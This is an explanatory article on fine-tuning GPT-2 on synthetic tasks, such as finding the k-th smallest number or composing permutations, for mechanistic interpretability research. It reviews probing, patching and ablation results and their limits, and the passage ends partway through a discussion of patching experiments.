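# Fine-Tuning GPT-2 on Synthetic Reasoning Tasks for Interpretability Research

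## What the method is and why researchers use it

Researchers fine-tune GPT-2 on synthetic reasoning tasks as a method in interpretability research, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. They take GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and train it further on an artificial problem, such as picking the second smallest number from a list. A short program generates the examples, so the researchers know the right answer to each one and at least one correct way to compute it. Once the model answers reliably, they examine its internal values to work out which computation produces the answers.

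The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares this field to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Researchers look for a mechanism, which is the sequence of internal computations by which a model turns an input into its answer. They often describe a mechanism as a circuit, a subset of the model's components and their connections that they claim carries out one behaviour.

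### GPT-2 and its parts

NVIDIA's *GPT-2* page lists four sizes of the model, with 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. "GPT-2" on its own usually means the smallest model. Some older texts give its size as 117 million parameters. OpenAI attributes the difference to an error in its original counts, in a notice that DagsHub reproduces.

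OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next token in a text. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. The training text was about 40 gigabytes of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, excluding Wikipedia, according to Hugging Face's *GPT-2* model card. A model that has been trained on general text but not yet for a particular task is called a pretrained model. Fine-tuning is further training of that model on a smaller, specific dataset.

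Computation starts with a lookup. Every token in the vocabulary has its own row of 768 numbers in a table, the embedding matrix, and that row supplies the vector that enters the network at the token's position (together with a second vector that marks the position itself). The vector then passes through 12 layers. Each layer adds two things to it:

*new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output*

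Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has 12 attention heads by default, according to Hugging Face's documentation, for a total of 144. For each position, a head computes weights that sum to one over only that position and earlier ones. It uses these weights to mix information from those positions, then adds the result to the current position. In a list of numbers, the last number's position can therefore collect information from the entire list, while the first number's position holds information only about that number. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. It expands the vector, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to 768 numbers.

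The running total at each position is called the residual stream. Because layers only add to it, the vector at any depth equals the original embedding plus the output of every component so far. A researcher can therefore isolate one head's contribution, subtract it or replace it, and then run the rest of the network. After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score (a logit) for each of the 50,257 tokens. The token with the highest score is the model's top prediction.

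### One study from start to finish

*Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a synthetic task in which the correct answer is the k-th smallest number in a list. A program draws 16 numbers at random from those that GPT-2 encodes as a single token. For example, if k = 2 and the list is shortened to 41, 7, 88, 23, 60, the answer is 23.

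The input can consist of the numbers alone because the question is the same for every example. The network learns from the correct answers in training whether to pick, for example, the second smallest number or the third smallest. Hou and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 for each value of k, where the task is to find the kth smallest number.

In fine-tuning, the network processes a list and outputs its scores, and the training algorithm shifts the weights slightly so that the correct number would score higher next time. The study went through 980,000 generated lists twice in batches of 256, for roughly 7,700 updates. Hou and colleagues generated another 10,000 lists for validation and testing. Random lists of this length are almost never identical, because even a pool of 100 numbers allows around 3 × 10³¹ ordered lists of 16. A network that had only memorized its training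 lists would therefore fail on nearly all the test lists.

The model fine-tuned for k = 2 got 99.42% of its test lists right, and the pretrained model got none. The pretrained model's score means little by itself, because a bare list of numbers doesn't indicate that the task is to find the second smallest. The fine-tuned model's high accuracy matters because researchers can only explain how a network solves a task if it does solve it.

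The interpretability work begins after fine-tuning. Hou and colleagues examined the attention weights at the last position and saw signs that the model works in two steps, in which the lower layers pick out the smallest numbers and the upper layers pick out the answer.

### Four tools for looking inside

Most studies of this kind use four tools. Probing and the logit lens read the network's internal values without changing them, and can show that information is present. Activation patching and ablation change those values and measure the effect on the output, which lets researchers show that the network uses the information.

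A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a chosen quantity from a model's internal values. To investigate whether the fine-tuned network computes the smallest number in a list as a step toward finding the second smallest, a researcher runs several thousand lists through it, records the 768 values at the last position after layer 6, and trains a linear classifier to predict the smallest number from them. If the classifier succeeds on new lists, the values encode the smallest number in some form. However, a flexible enough classifier can do the comparison itself, so researchers keep probes simple and run the same probe on an untrained network with random weights as a baseline. Even if the information is present, the later layers may not use it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept probing as evidence that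 a model encodes a property, but not as evidence that the model uses it.

The logit lens treats an intermediate layer as if it were the last. The researcher takes the residual stream after, say, layer 8, rescales it the way the network rescales its final vector, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix:

*scores at layer 8 = normalise(vector after layer 8) × unembedding matrix*

On the list 41, 7, 88, 23, 60, the top-scoring token might be 7 after layer 8 and 23 after layer 11. That would suggest, but not prove, that the network computes the smallest number first. The lens assumes that middle layers store information in the format the output step requires, and often they don't. Barez and colleagues point out that the tokens it produces show at most what information could be recovered from the vector.

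Activation patching replaces internal values in one run with those from another run. Take the same list and a copy in which 15 replaces 60, so that the second smallest number changes from 23 to 15. The researcher runs both lists, saves the vector at the last position after layer 9 of the second run, and inserts it at the same place in the first run. If the output switches from 23 to 15, the inserted vector carried the answer, or something that determines it. (15 isn't even in the first list, so it can't have come from anywhere else.) The usual measure of the effect is a difference:

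*effect = score in the normal run − score in the patched run*

where the score might be the logit of 23 minus the logit of 15. Location matters a lot here. Patching the last position after the final layer will always transfer the answer, because the output depends on nothing else. The informative result is the earliest layer at which the switch works, or the particular head that is enough to cause it.

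Ablation removes or zeroes a component and checks whether performance falls. If the researcher zeroes one head in layer 3 and accuracy drops from 99% to 33%, two thirds of the performance depended on that head. Damaging any part of the network may cause some drop, so Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the result with the drop from ablating random components of the same size. A result with no drop is harder to interpret, because networks often hold the same information in several places and accuracy can survive the loss of a head the network was using.

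Ablation tests whether a component is necessary for a behaviour. To test whether a circuit is sufficient, researchers overwrite everything outside it and check that the behaviour persists. According to Barez and colleagues, circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and a circuit typically explains 60–80% of a behaviour's variance.

### Why use an artificial task

Researchers use synthetic tasks mainly because they can write down a correct procedure for solving them, which nobody can do for predicting the next word of a newspaper article. For example, the steps for finding the second smallest number in a list are easy to state, and so are the intermediate results that a network following them would have to compute. The program that generates the list can also output the smallest number, the rank of every entry, or anything else a researcher wants to train a probe on,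 so no human has to label the data.

A program can also produce unlimited matched examples for patching, which requires pairs of inputs that differ in only one respect. Such pairs are hard to build in ordinary English because changing a word's meaning may also change the tone, grammar or number of tokens. Swapping 60 for 15 in a list changes only that number, and the researcher can repeat the swap across thousands of lists. Testing that many examples also offers some protection against cherry-picking, which Barez and colleagues name as a common problem in interpretability work.

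Researchers have only one behaviour to explain in the fine-tuned network, and it ends in a single token. This suits most current methods for finding circuits, which explain the choice of one token at a time. When a model writes an essay or a long argument, the behaviour extends over hundreds of tokens, and researchers don't yet have a good way to summarise the computation behind all of them.

A 124-million-parameter model also takes little compute to fine-tune, so researchers can repeat the training many times and see whether a circuit comes back. Repeating the entire pretraining of a large commercial model would take far more. Hou and colleagues trained eight models, one for each value of k, tried updating only some of the weights (attention, MLP or bias terms), and reran their experiments with different seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run. Other seeds gave roughly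 the same results. Updating only the attention weights or only the MLP weights produced attention patterns much like those of full fine-tuning. Updating only the bias terms did not, and that model got just 76.84% of its test lists right.

### Why start from a pretrained model, and why GPT-2

None of these advantages requires a pretrained model, and many researchers train small networks from scratch on the same lists. One reason to start from pretrained weights is that people who use language models adapt pretrained ones, so a mechanism that forms on top of pretrained weights is closer to what is in the models they use. Another is that pretraining may have already produced useful components, such as embeddings that reflect the size of a number.

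The list study offers only weak evidence for that second argument. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-2's attention already varies a little with the size of the numbers, and the largest number in the list often gets slightly more attention in layer 11. But Hou and colleagues used random weights only as a baseline for their probe and report no GPT-2 trained from scratch on the task, so their results don't show whether pretraining helped. Pretrained weights also have a drawback. The network already contains many mechanisms for writing English, so a mechanism found after fine-tuning could be new or could have existed before it.

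Habit and existing infrastructure explain much of why researchers use GPT-2, a model from 2019. The tools already run on it, and new results are easy to compare with old ones. Hugging Face, which hosts the model, counted 10.1 million downloads in a single month, though most of those probably had nothing to do with interpretability. The logit lens, an interpretability technique, was first used on GPT-2. As one example of its continued use, COAI Research's *Tutorial 1* demonstrates the technique on a newer Llama model but tells readers to load GPT-2 if they want to reproduce the original work exactly.

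GPT-2 is also convenient because it encodes many numbers as single tokens, so each number in a list can occupy one position and the answer can take one prediction. If a tokenizer splits numbers into pieces, the researcher first has to explain how the network combines them.

GPT-2 also uses the same table of vectors for its input and output embeddings. The table has 50,257 × 768 entries (about 38.6 million), nearly a third of the model's parameters. The vector that represents "23" in the input is therefore also the vector used to score "23" as an output. A researcher testing whether an attention head writes "23" into the residual stream can check one direction instead of two. The middle layers may still represent "23" differently.

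### Where the method sits among the alternatives

Researchers often call setups like this toy models, a term that covers several quite different things. Ziming Liu (2026), in *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?*, sorts them by whether the network is simple or complex and, independently, whether the data is simple or complex.

| | Simple network | Complex network |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple data** | Zone 1: much of machine-learning theory | Zone 2: controlled tasks with realistic language models |
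| **Complex data** | Zone 3: simple models of observed data, as in traditional science | Zone 4: mainstream modern AI |

Liu counts everything outside Zone 4 as a toy model. He doesn't discuss GPT-2, but fine-tuning it on generated lists fits Zone 2 best, because a few lines of code produce the data, while the network has 12 layers and was pretrained on 40 gigabytes of web text. Liu treats simplicity as a matter of degree, and this setup is near the simple end of Zone 2 because GPT-2 is small by current standards. Training a two-layer network from scratch on the same lists would be in Zone 1. Such a network is easier to analyze completely, but it has less in common with the language models people use.

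Liu addresses the standard objection that a result from a toy model may not carry over to real systems, or may carry over for unrelated reasons. He proposes interpolation, which means changing one feature at a time to move from the toy towards the real system, and studying the point where the behaviour changes. Hou and colleagues do a little of this by lengthening the lists from 16 numbers to 64 and by trying a smaller and a larger version of GPT-2. Researchers still disagree about how far findings from small models hold for large ones.

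### A correct procedure may not be the model's procedure

The method is attractive mainly because the researcher knows a procedure that gives the right answer, but its biggest difficulty is that training doesn't force the network to use that procedure. Training adjusts the weights according to the final answer, so any internal computation that outputs the right number is good enough.

One possibility is a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on the task's data without the procedure the task was meant to require. Suppose the program draws 16 different numbers between 1 and 100. The second smallest will usually be near 10. Without comparing the numbers to each other, a network could output whichever one is closest to 10 and be right on about a third of the lists, against one in sixteen for a random pick. An accuracy of 99% rules out that shortcut. On tasks with fewer possible inputs, or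 with regularities that the programmer overlooked, a shortcut can score far higher, and researchers can't detect it from accuracy alone.

A network that finds the second-smallest number in a list with perfect accuracy could be using any of several methods. It could find the smallest number and then the smallest of the rest. It could sort the list and take the second entry, or count for each number how many others are smaller and choose the one with a count of one. All of these methods give the correct answer on every list. A probe that recovers the smallest number wouldn't show which one the network uses, because a fully sorted list also contains the smallest number.

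To tell the candidate mechanisms apart, a researcher needs an intervention for which they predict different outputs. For the earlier list, 41, 7, 88, 23, 60, one candidate is that the network stores the smallest number, 7, and then computes the smallest entry above it. If so, replacing the stored 7 with a stored 30 from another run should change the answer from 23 to 41. If the answer stays at 23, that account is probably wrong, unless the network keeps a second copy of the 7 somewhere the researcher hasn't looked.

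## Reading the reasoning steps from attention: finding the k-th smallest number

Hou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to find the k-th smallest number in a list. They had one candidate procedure in mind, in which the network first finds the k smallest numbers and then picks the largest of them. They draw it as a reasoning tree, with the k smallest numbers as leaves and the answer as the root. For the list 41, 7, 88, 23, 60 and k = 3, the leaves are 7, 23 and 41, and the root is 41. When k = 1, the tree is a single node, because the smallest number is already the answer.

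They then built a probe called MechanisticProbe to find out how much of this tree they could recover from the network's attention weights. They presented the study at EMNLP, a natural language processing conference, in December 2023.

### From attention weights to a score

For a list of 16 numbers, each of GPT-2's 144 attention heads produces a 16 × 16 table of weights, which makes 36,864 weights in total. That is too many inputs for a simple probe, so Hou and colleagues keep only the 2,304 weights from the last position, where the network produces its answer. They then average over the 12 heads in each layer, which leaves 192 weights. Each number in the list then has 12 weights, one per layer.

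They could also have combined the layers by multiplying attention weights along every path from an input token to the output, as some researchers do. Hou and colleagues prove that this goes wrong in deep models of GPT-2's type. Suppose every position gives the first token a weight of at least ε in every layer. The share that the calculation credits to all the other tokens then shrinks to at most 1 − ε of its previous value with each layer, so after L layers:

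*share of the first token ≥ 1 − (1 − ε)^L*

With ε = 0.1 and 12 layers, the first token gets at least 72% of the credit, whatever the task. The probe therefore uses each layer's attention weights as they are.

The classifier uses k-nearest neighbours (this k is unrelated to the k of the task). It has no weights to train. It stores labelled examples and gives each new case the most common label among the stored examples most similar to it. Hou and colleagues use it to predict whether a number is among the k smallest and which of the k smallest is the answer. Here, the selection score is the result for the first question, and the ordering score is the result for the second.

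The probe's score is macro F1, which averages the classifier's F1 over the classes so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. When k = 1, only one number in 16 is relevant, so a classifier that always answers "not relevant" would be right 94% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only 48.4 out of 100. The attention weights of an untrained GPT-2 give 48.38, so for k = 1 the probe gets essentially no information about which numbers are relevant from a network with random weights.

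Hou and colleagues use that untrained network as the zero point of their scale:

*score = (S − S_rand) / (1 − S_rand)*

S is the probe's F1 on the network under study, and S_rand is its F1 on the untrained network, which has random weights. A score of 0 means the probe does no better than on the untrained network, and a score of 1 means it makes no mistakes. For k = 1, the fine-tuned model has a selection F1 of 0.9636, so its score is (0.9636 − 0.4838) / (1 − 0.4838) = 0.4798 / 0.5162, or about 0.93. The pretrained model's F1 is 0.5204, which gives a score of about 0.07.

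### Before and after fine-tuning

The table gives Hou and colleagues' results for all eight values of k, with scores multiplied by 100 and all figures rounded to one decimal place. The pretrained model's accuracy was 0% for every k.

| k | Accuracy, fine-tuned (%) | Selection score, pretrained | Selection score, fine-tuned | Ordering score, pretrained | Ordering score, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
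| 1 | 99.6 | 7.1 | 92.9 | – | – |
| 2 | 99.4 | 5.9 | 93.7 | 20.7 | 98.1 |
| 3 | 98.2 | 13.5 | 91.6 | 13.6 | 95.8 |
| 4 | 94.9 | 20.7 | 88.3 | 8.0 | 92.5 |
| 5 | 93.4 | 24.2 | 87.5 | 13.8 | 88.2 |
| 6 | 92.6 | 24.8 | 86.9 | 11.2 | 95.1 |
| 7 | 91.4 | 25.9 | 76.6 | < 1 | 91.6 |
| 8 | 91.3 | 22.3 | 78.7 | 1.1 | 93.9 |

Fine-tuning changes what the attention weights contain. The selection score rises from 7.09 to 92.94 for k = 1 and from 22.30 to 78.73 for k = 8. The ordering score is above 88 for every fine-tuned model and never above 21 for the pretrained one. The pretrained model's selection scores aren't zero, which fits the fact that its attention is already slightly sensitive to the size of the numbers.

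Hou and colleagues also ran the probe on the attention from layer 1, then from layers 1 and 2, and so on up to all 12. The selection score is high after the first few layers and climbs slowly from there, while the ordering score doesn't become high until layer 10. They take this as further evidence for the two steps they had seen in the attention weights.

### The pruning test

A network might encode the tree without using it, as Hou and colleagues acknowledge, so they also tried removing attention heads. They sorted the heads by what they attend to, and measured this by entropy:

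*entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ*

For size entropy, pᵢ is the share of a head's attention that goes to the i-th smallest number, averaged over the test lists. For position entropy, it is the share that goes to the i-th position. With base-2 logarithms, a head that spreads its attention evenly over 16 options has an entropy of 4, and a head that attends to only one option has 0. A head with low size entropy therefore specialises in numbers of a certain rank. Most heads in the fine-tuned models specialise in either size or position.

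Removing the 10% of heads with the lowest size entropy (about 14 of 144) caused a large drop in accuracy, while removing the 40% with the lowest position entropy (about 58) made little difference. For k = 1, accuracy stayed high even with 90% of heads removed. Hou and colleagues take this as evidence of a causal link between their probing scores and the model's performance, and conclude that the model reasons by following the tree.

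The experiment shows that the network relies on size-sensitive heads, but not that it follows the tree. The position heads are a useful comparison group because they rule out the possibility that losing any 14 heads would do the same damage. However, the lists are random, so a number's position is unrelated to its size, and a head that always attends to position 5 can't help under any algorithm. Size-sensitive heads would help under almost any algorithm, and a network that sorts the list, or counts how many numbers are smaller than each entry, would also fail without them.

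One could test the tree by removing size-sensitive heads from only the upper layers and examining the wrong answers. If the lower layers had already found the k smallest numbers, most wrong answers should be among those numbers. Hou and colleagues report only overall accuracy.

### Other procedures with the same scores

The probing scores could also be explained without any layer selecting a set of k numbers. If some heads attend more to smaller numbers, with the weight falling smoothly as the numbers grow, the classifier would still get many cases right, because the numbers with the highest weights would usually be the smallest. In the attention maps of the fine-tuned models, however, the lower layers concentrate on roughly the k smallest numbers. This is evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, in which the attention pattern does not change with k.

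The ordering score has an even simpler explanation. A network can output a number from the list by copying it, which requires attention from the last position to that number. Any algorithm that ends by copying the answer would put strong attention on it in the upper layers.

The same problem affects another experiment, with lists of 64 numbers and values of k up to 32. As k grew, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to around 15%. The selection score stayed above 30, but the ordering score dropped to zero at about k = 20. Hou and colleagues infer that the model works in two steps and that the later step fails first. They may be right, but a model that outputs the wrong number will probably also attend to the wrong number, so the ordering score should fall along with accuracy under almost any algorithm. A rough preference for small numbers would be enough to keep the selection score above zero.

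### What the averaging and the baseline leave out

Hou and colleagues list averaging over heads as a limitation of their work because different heads can have different functions. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) show how much heads can differ in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*. They trained a one-layer transformer with two heads from scratch to sort lists of ten numbers between 0 and 50. At each output step, the model attends to the smallest number in the list that is larger than the one it has just written, and copies it. This algorithm depends on the numbers' sizes but doesn't involve a set of the k smallest numbers.

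The heads shared this work in two ways. In some models, each head copied its own ranges of numbers. In others, one head copied numbers and the other suppressed copying by lowering the scores of the numbers it attended to. Which method a model learned depended largely on the gaps between neighbouring numbers in its training lists. Models split the range when the average gap was about 4.7 and developed suppression when it was 2.2.

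Averaging would treat a head that copies a number the same as one that suppresses it, because both attend to the number. This could matter for Hou and colleagues' models, because researchers have found copy-suppressing heads in pretrained GPT-2 as well. Many other pretrained GPT-2 heads attend mostly to the first token, especially in the early layers, according to *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026). If they still do so after fine-tuning on lists, they add weight to whichever number comes first.

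The baseline also limits what the scores can show, because an untrained network can't show what the probe would find in a network that had learned something else. A GPT-2 fine-tuned on the same lists for another task, such as finding the largest number, would test this better. If the probe recovered the k smallest numbers from that model too, the scores wouldn't be evidence for this particular tree. The untrained network also scores above chance for k = 2, with an ordering F1 of 73.18, when guessing between two numbers would give about 50.

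In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 small on arithmetic word problems in several ways. One version, CODI, uses latent tokens, which are internal vectors fed back to the model as its next input in place of written reasoning steps. Earlier researchers had used the logit lens to find intermediate results of calculations in these vectors, and described the vectors as a scratchpad. Aswal and colleagues trained a matched comparison model with fixed, learned tokens in the same positions and no feedback. Intermediate results appeared at those positions more often overall than in CODI, so their presence can't show that the feedback produces a scratchpad.

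### LLaMA: high accuracy with low scores, and the reverse

Hou and colleagues also applied the probe to LLaMA, a model with 7 billion parameters, on two tasks in ordinary language. In ProofWriter, the model is given a set of facts and rules and must decide whether a statement is true. The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) is a set of multiple-choice science questions. The researchers tested the pretrained model with four worked examples in its prompt. For ProofWriter, they also tested a version with fine-tuned attention weights. For these tasks, the selection score measures whether the probe can pick out the useful statements, and the ordering score measures whether it can place them in the tree. This table covers only questions that need one reasoning step.

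| Model | Task | Accuracy (%) | Selection score | Ordering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, 4 examples | ProofWriter, 4 statements | 95.12 | 44.83 | 93.34 |
| Pretrained, 4 examples | ProofWriter, 24 statements | 86.13 | 9.39 | 80.32 |
| Fine-tuned | ProofWriter, 4 statements | 100 | 48.14 | 96.22 |
| Fine-tuned | ProofWriter, 24 statements | 100 | 17.33 | 94.42 |
| Pretrained, 4 examples | ARC | 56.32 | 97.49 | 61.73 |

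The fine-tuned model answers every ProofWriter question with 24 statements correctly, but its selection score is only 17.33. Unless it has a shortcut, it must separate the useful statements from the useless ones, yet the probe mostly fails to detect this. A few heads could do the selecting, and averaging across heads could hide it. The model could also combine a fact with a rule at the rule's own position, which the probe for LLaMA would miss because it covers only attention between the question and the statements. If the model does have a shortcut, its perfect accuracy isn't evidence of reasoning. In either case, a low score doesn't show that the model skips a step.

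ARC shows the opposite pattern. The probe identifies the useful statements almost perfectly, but the model answers just over half the questions correctly, so attending to the right statements is not enough to produce a right answer.

Hou and colleagues write that the fine-tuned LLaMA always has higher scores than the pretrained one, and that fine-tuning makes the model follow the tree more clearly. But in their results for ProofWriter questions where the model only has to find the relevant statement, the selection score fell from 57.21 to 49.08 after fine-tuning, even though accuracy rose from 81.72% to 100%.

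The ordering score correlates better with performance. Hou and colleagues drew 2,048 random samples of 64 to 128 ProofWriter questions and compared the pretrained model's accuracy and scores across them. Accuracy correlated at 0.71 with the ordering score and 0.27 with the selection score. They also negated one useless statement in each question, which shouldn't change the answer. Accuracy fell by around 10% where the ordering score was below 0.7 and rose by about 4% where it was high. These are only correlations, and easy questions could produce both high scores and reliable answers. In the table, for example, the pretrained model's accuracy and scores are all lower with 24 statements than with 4.

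For ProofWriter, Hou and colleagues left out every question that needs more than one step, about 30% of the data, because these can have several correct trees. In their example, the given fact is that Erin is cold, and the rules are that cold people are rough and rough people are white. A model can apply the rules to Erin one at a time, or first merge them into the rule that cold people are white. Both routes lead to the same answer, and Hou and colleagues write that they don't know which one the model uses. The list task has the same ambiguity, but they assume a single tree for it.

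They also acknowledge that the tasks are simple and that each answer is a single token, so the analysis doesn't cover problems that models can solve only by writing out a chain of thought.

### Can attention weights explain a model's answer?

Researchers were already arguing about attention weights as explanations several years before this study. The formula for an attention head shows why there is something to argue about:

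*head output = sum over positions of (attention weight × value vector)*

The value vector is the information that the head takes from a position. The attention weight only scales this vector, so a large weight on a vector close to zero adds almost nothing to the head's output.

Jain and Wallace opened the dispute with *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, different weights should lead to different predictions. But they could often construct weights that focused on entirely different words and left the output practically the same, and randomly shuffling the weights often changed little. The same year, Serrano and Smith removed words in order of their attention weight. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) reports that they often had to remove many words before the model's decision changed, though the words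 with the highest weights usually mattered more than those with the lowest.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that these results don't make attention useless as an explanation. According to the same survey, they transferred the learned weights to a simpler network without attention. That network did much better than when it was trained alone, so the weights must have contained something useful. They also found it hard to train a whole network to give the same answers with very different attention. But on some datasets, the original model did about as well with uniform attention. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) credits Wiegreffe and Pinter with distinguishing plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which describe what the model actually does.

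That exchange doesn't apply directly to GPT-2. It mostly concerned BiLSTM text classifiers, an older kind of network with a single attention mechanism, as *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out. GPT-2 has many heads, with MLPs between them. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) defends attention in a modified form. It projects the weights to a version that the output determines uniquely, and shows that swapping one set of these weights for another does change the predictions.

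Evidence from transformers has mostly come from removing heads. Kadem and Zheng describe work by Michel and colleagues on BERT, a language model that also has 144 heads. Most of those heads contributed little to performance, and the ones with the highest average attention weights weren't necessarily the most important. Another study found that heads attending to neighbouring positions were among the least important, similar to what Hou and colleagues found for position heads in GPT-2.

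*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct challenge to reading an algorithm from attention. Wen and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on sequences of nested brackets, where the model has to predict which brackets can come next. The textbook procedure keeps a stack of open brackets, and earlier researchers had seen attention heads that focus on the last unmatched one. Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer doesn't need this pattern. A matched pair of brackets doesn't affect what can follow, so the model only needs the contributions of the two brackets to cancel out, which can happen even if attention is completely uniform. In their experiments, models with at least 97% accuracy had very different attention patterns, most of which didn't resemble a stack.

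These results are consistent with those for GPT-2, where the attention weights do match the proposed tree. But they make a matching pattern weaker evidence of the algorithm a network uses, because networks that solve the same task can have very different attention patterns.

Barez and colleagues don't count probing alone as mechanistic interpretability, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, then confirming them, for example with causal interventions. Probes of other internal values need the same confirmation. *H-Probes* (2026) looks for trees in the residual stream instead of in attention, using reasoning and chat models that had to navigate a tree. Its linear probes recovered the depth of nodes and the distance between them, even for deeper trees than the probes were trained on, and ablating the relevant directions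 had consistent effects on the tree tasks. The paper still draws more cautious conclusions than Hou and colleagues do, conceding that its experiments can't rule out every other explanation.

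## Testing candidate algorithms by intervention: permutations and paths through trees

Hou and colleagues looked for signs of a single algorithm in the attention weights. In a stronger design, researchers list several algorithms that could solve the task, predict what patching and probing would show for each, and check which prediction holds. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) did this in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* with models that track objects as they change places.

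### Permutation composition

The model reads a series of instructions for rearranging a row of objects and must output the resulting order. Each instruction is a permutation, and carrying out several in a row is permutation composition. Li and colleagues write a permutation as a string of target positions. For example, 42315 sends the first object to position 4 and the fourth to position 1, and leaves the others in place, so it turns ABCDE into DBCAE. The next instruction might be 12534, which sends the third object to position 5, the fourth to position 3 and the fifth to position 4, giving DBAEC.

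This is an example of state tracking, where a model has to work out the current situation from a series of changes. Models also need state tracking to follow the value of a variable through a program or the positions of the pieces in a chess game. Barrington proved in the 1980s that the problem of tracking permutations of five objects is complete for NC¹, a complexity class that includes simulating a finite automaton and evaluating a Boolean expression. Any problem in the class can be translated into the five-object problem, so permutations of five objects can stand in for many state-tracking tasks. The proof is about how hard these problems are, though, and a network could still use a different mechanism for each. Li and colleagues leave open whether networks do.

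Theory also limits which algorithms a transformer can use. According to *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026), transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision are in the complexity class TC⁰. Most theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹. If they are right, no such transformer can solve the five-object problem at every length. A transformer can still solve it up to a given length, with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of that length. The three-object problem is in TC⁰, so a fixed number of layers is enough for it.

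Li and colleagues generated a million sequences of 100 permutations for each problem and used 90% of them for training. Their default was a pretrained 12-layer model with 160 million parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. They also trained GPT-2, other sizes of both models, and versions with random starting weights.

The models had to output the current order after every instruction. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) identifies this explicit training on intermediate states as a difference from its own experiments. The models never received their earlier answers as input, so they couldn't use them as written reasoning steps. But the training still rewarded them for computing the order at every position, so a model trained only on the final order might learn a different mechanism.

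### Four candidate algorithms

Suppose the objects start as ABCDE and each of eight instructions swaps the objects in two positions:

| Instruction | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | a₄ | a₅ | a₆ | a₇ | a₈ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions swapped | 1, 2 | 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 1, 5 | 2, 3 | 1, 2 |

The sequential algorithm applies the instructions from left to right. The order becomes BACDE, then BCADE, and eventually EDBAC. Each step depends on the result of the previous one, so each layer can apply only one instruction, and a 12-layer network could apply only about a dozen.

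The parallel algorithm uses the same small number of layers for any length. For three objects, a network can do this by tracking whether the number of swaps is odd or even, and the number of rotations modulo 3. For five objects, no such algorithm works at every length if TC⁰ and NC¹ are different.

The associative algorithm relies on the fact that grouping doesn't affect the result, so a₁a₂a₃a₄ = (a₁a₂)(a₃a₄). The network can combine neighbouring instructions first and then combine the results:

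| Layer | Groups of instructions | What each group would do to ABCDE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a₁a₂, a₃a₄, a₅a₆, a₇a₈ | BCADE, BACED, EBDCA, CABDE |
| 2 | a₁ to a₄, a₅ to a₈ | CBAED, DEBCA |
| 3 | a₁ to a₈ | EDBAC |

DEBCA is the order the last four instructions would produce from a fresh row, ABCDE. The objects are never in that order. Applying the same rearrangement to CBAED, the order after the first four instructions, gives EDBAC. The network therefore combines rearrangements, and mostly doesn't work out the order after each instruction.

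In general, the vector at position t after layer l holds the combined effect of the last 2ˡ instructions, or of all of them if there are fewer:

*vector at position t after layer l = aₜ₋₂ˡ₊₁ … aₜ*

Seven layers are enough for 100 instructions, because 2⁷ = 128.

The parity-associative algorithm starts with a simpler calculation. Any permutation takes either an even or an odd number of swaps to produce, and this is its parity. The parity of a whole sequence depends only on how many of its instructions are odd:

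*parity of the result = sum of the instructions' parities, modulo 2*

A network can count odd instructions in a few layers, because the count doesn't depend on their sequence. Five objects have 5! = 120 possible orders, 60 even and 60 odd. The eight swaps above must give an even order, which leaves 60 candidates. EDBAC is one of them, but DEBAC is one swap away from EDBAC and therefore odd.

The network then has to find the right order among the 60. In this algorithm, it combines the remaining information, which Li and colleagues call the parity complement, in pairs, fours and eights, as the associative algorithm does. They deliberately don't specify how the network combines it, and their results suggest that it does so in rather brittle ways that differ from one training run to the next.

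### What each algorithm predicts

To tell the algorithms apart, Li and colleagues used pairs of sequences that differ only in the first instruction. If a₁ swaps positions 1 and 3 instead of 1 and 2, for example, the final order is EDCBA instead of EDBAC. They call the original sequence clean and the altered one corrupted. They run the model on the corrupted sequence, but at one layer they replace the vectors at the first t positions with those from the clean run. They then measure how far the output moves back towards the clean answer, using the normalised logit difference:

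*NLD = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)*

LD is the log probability of the clean answer minus that of the corrupted answer. Suppose LD is 8 in the clean run and −8 in the corrupted run. If patching raises it to 8, the NLD is 1, and the patch has fully restored the clean answer. If patching raises it only to 0, the NLD is (0 + 8) / (8 + 8) = 0.5, and the model gives both answers the same probability.

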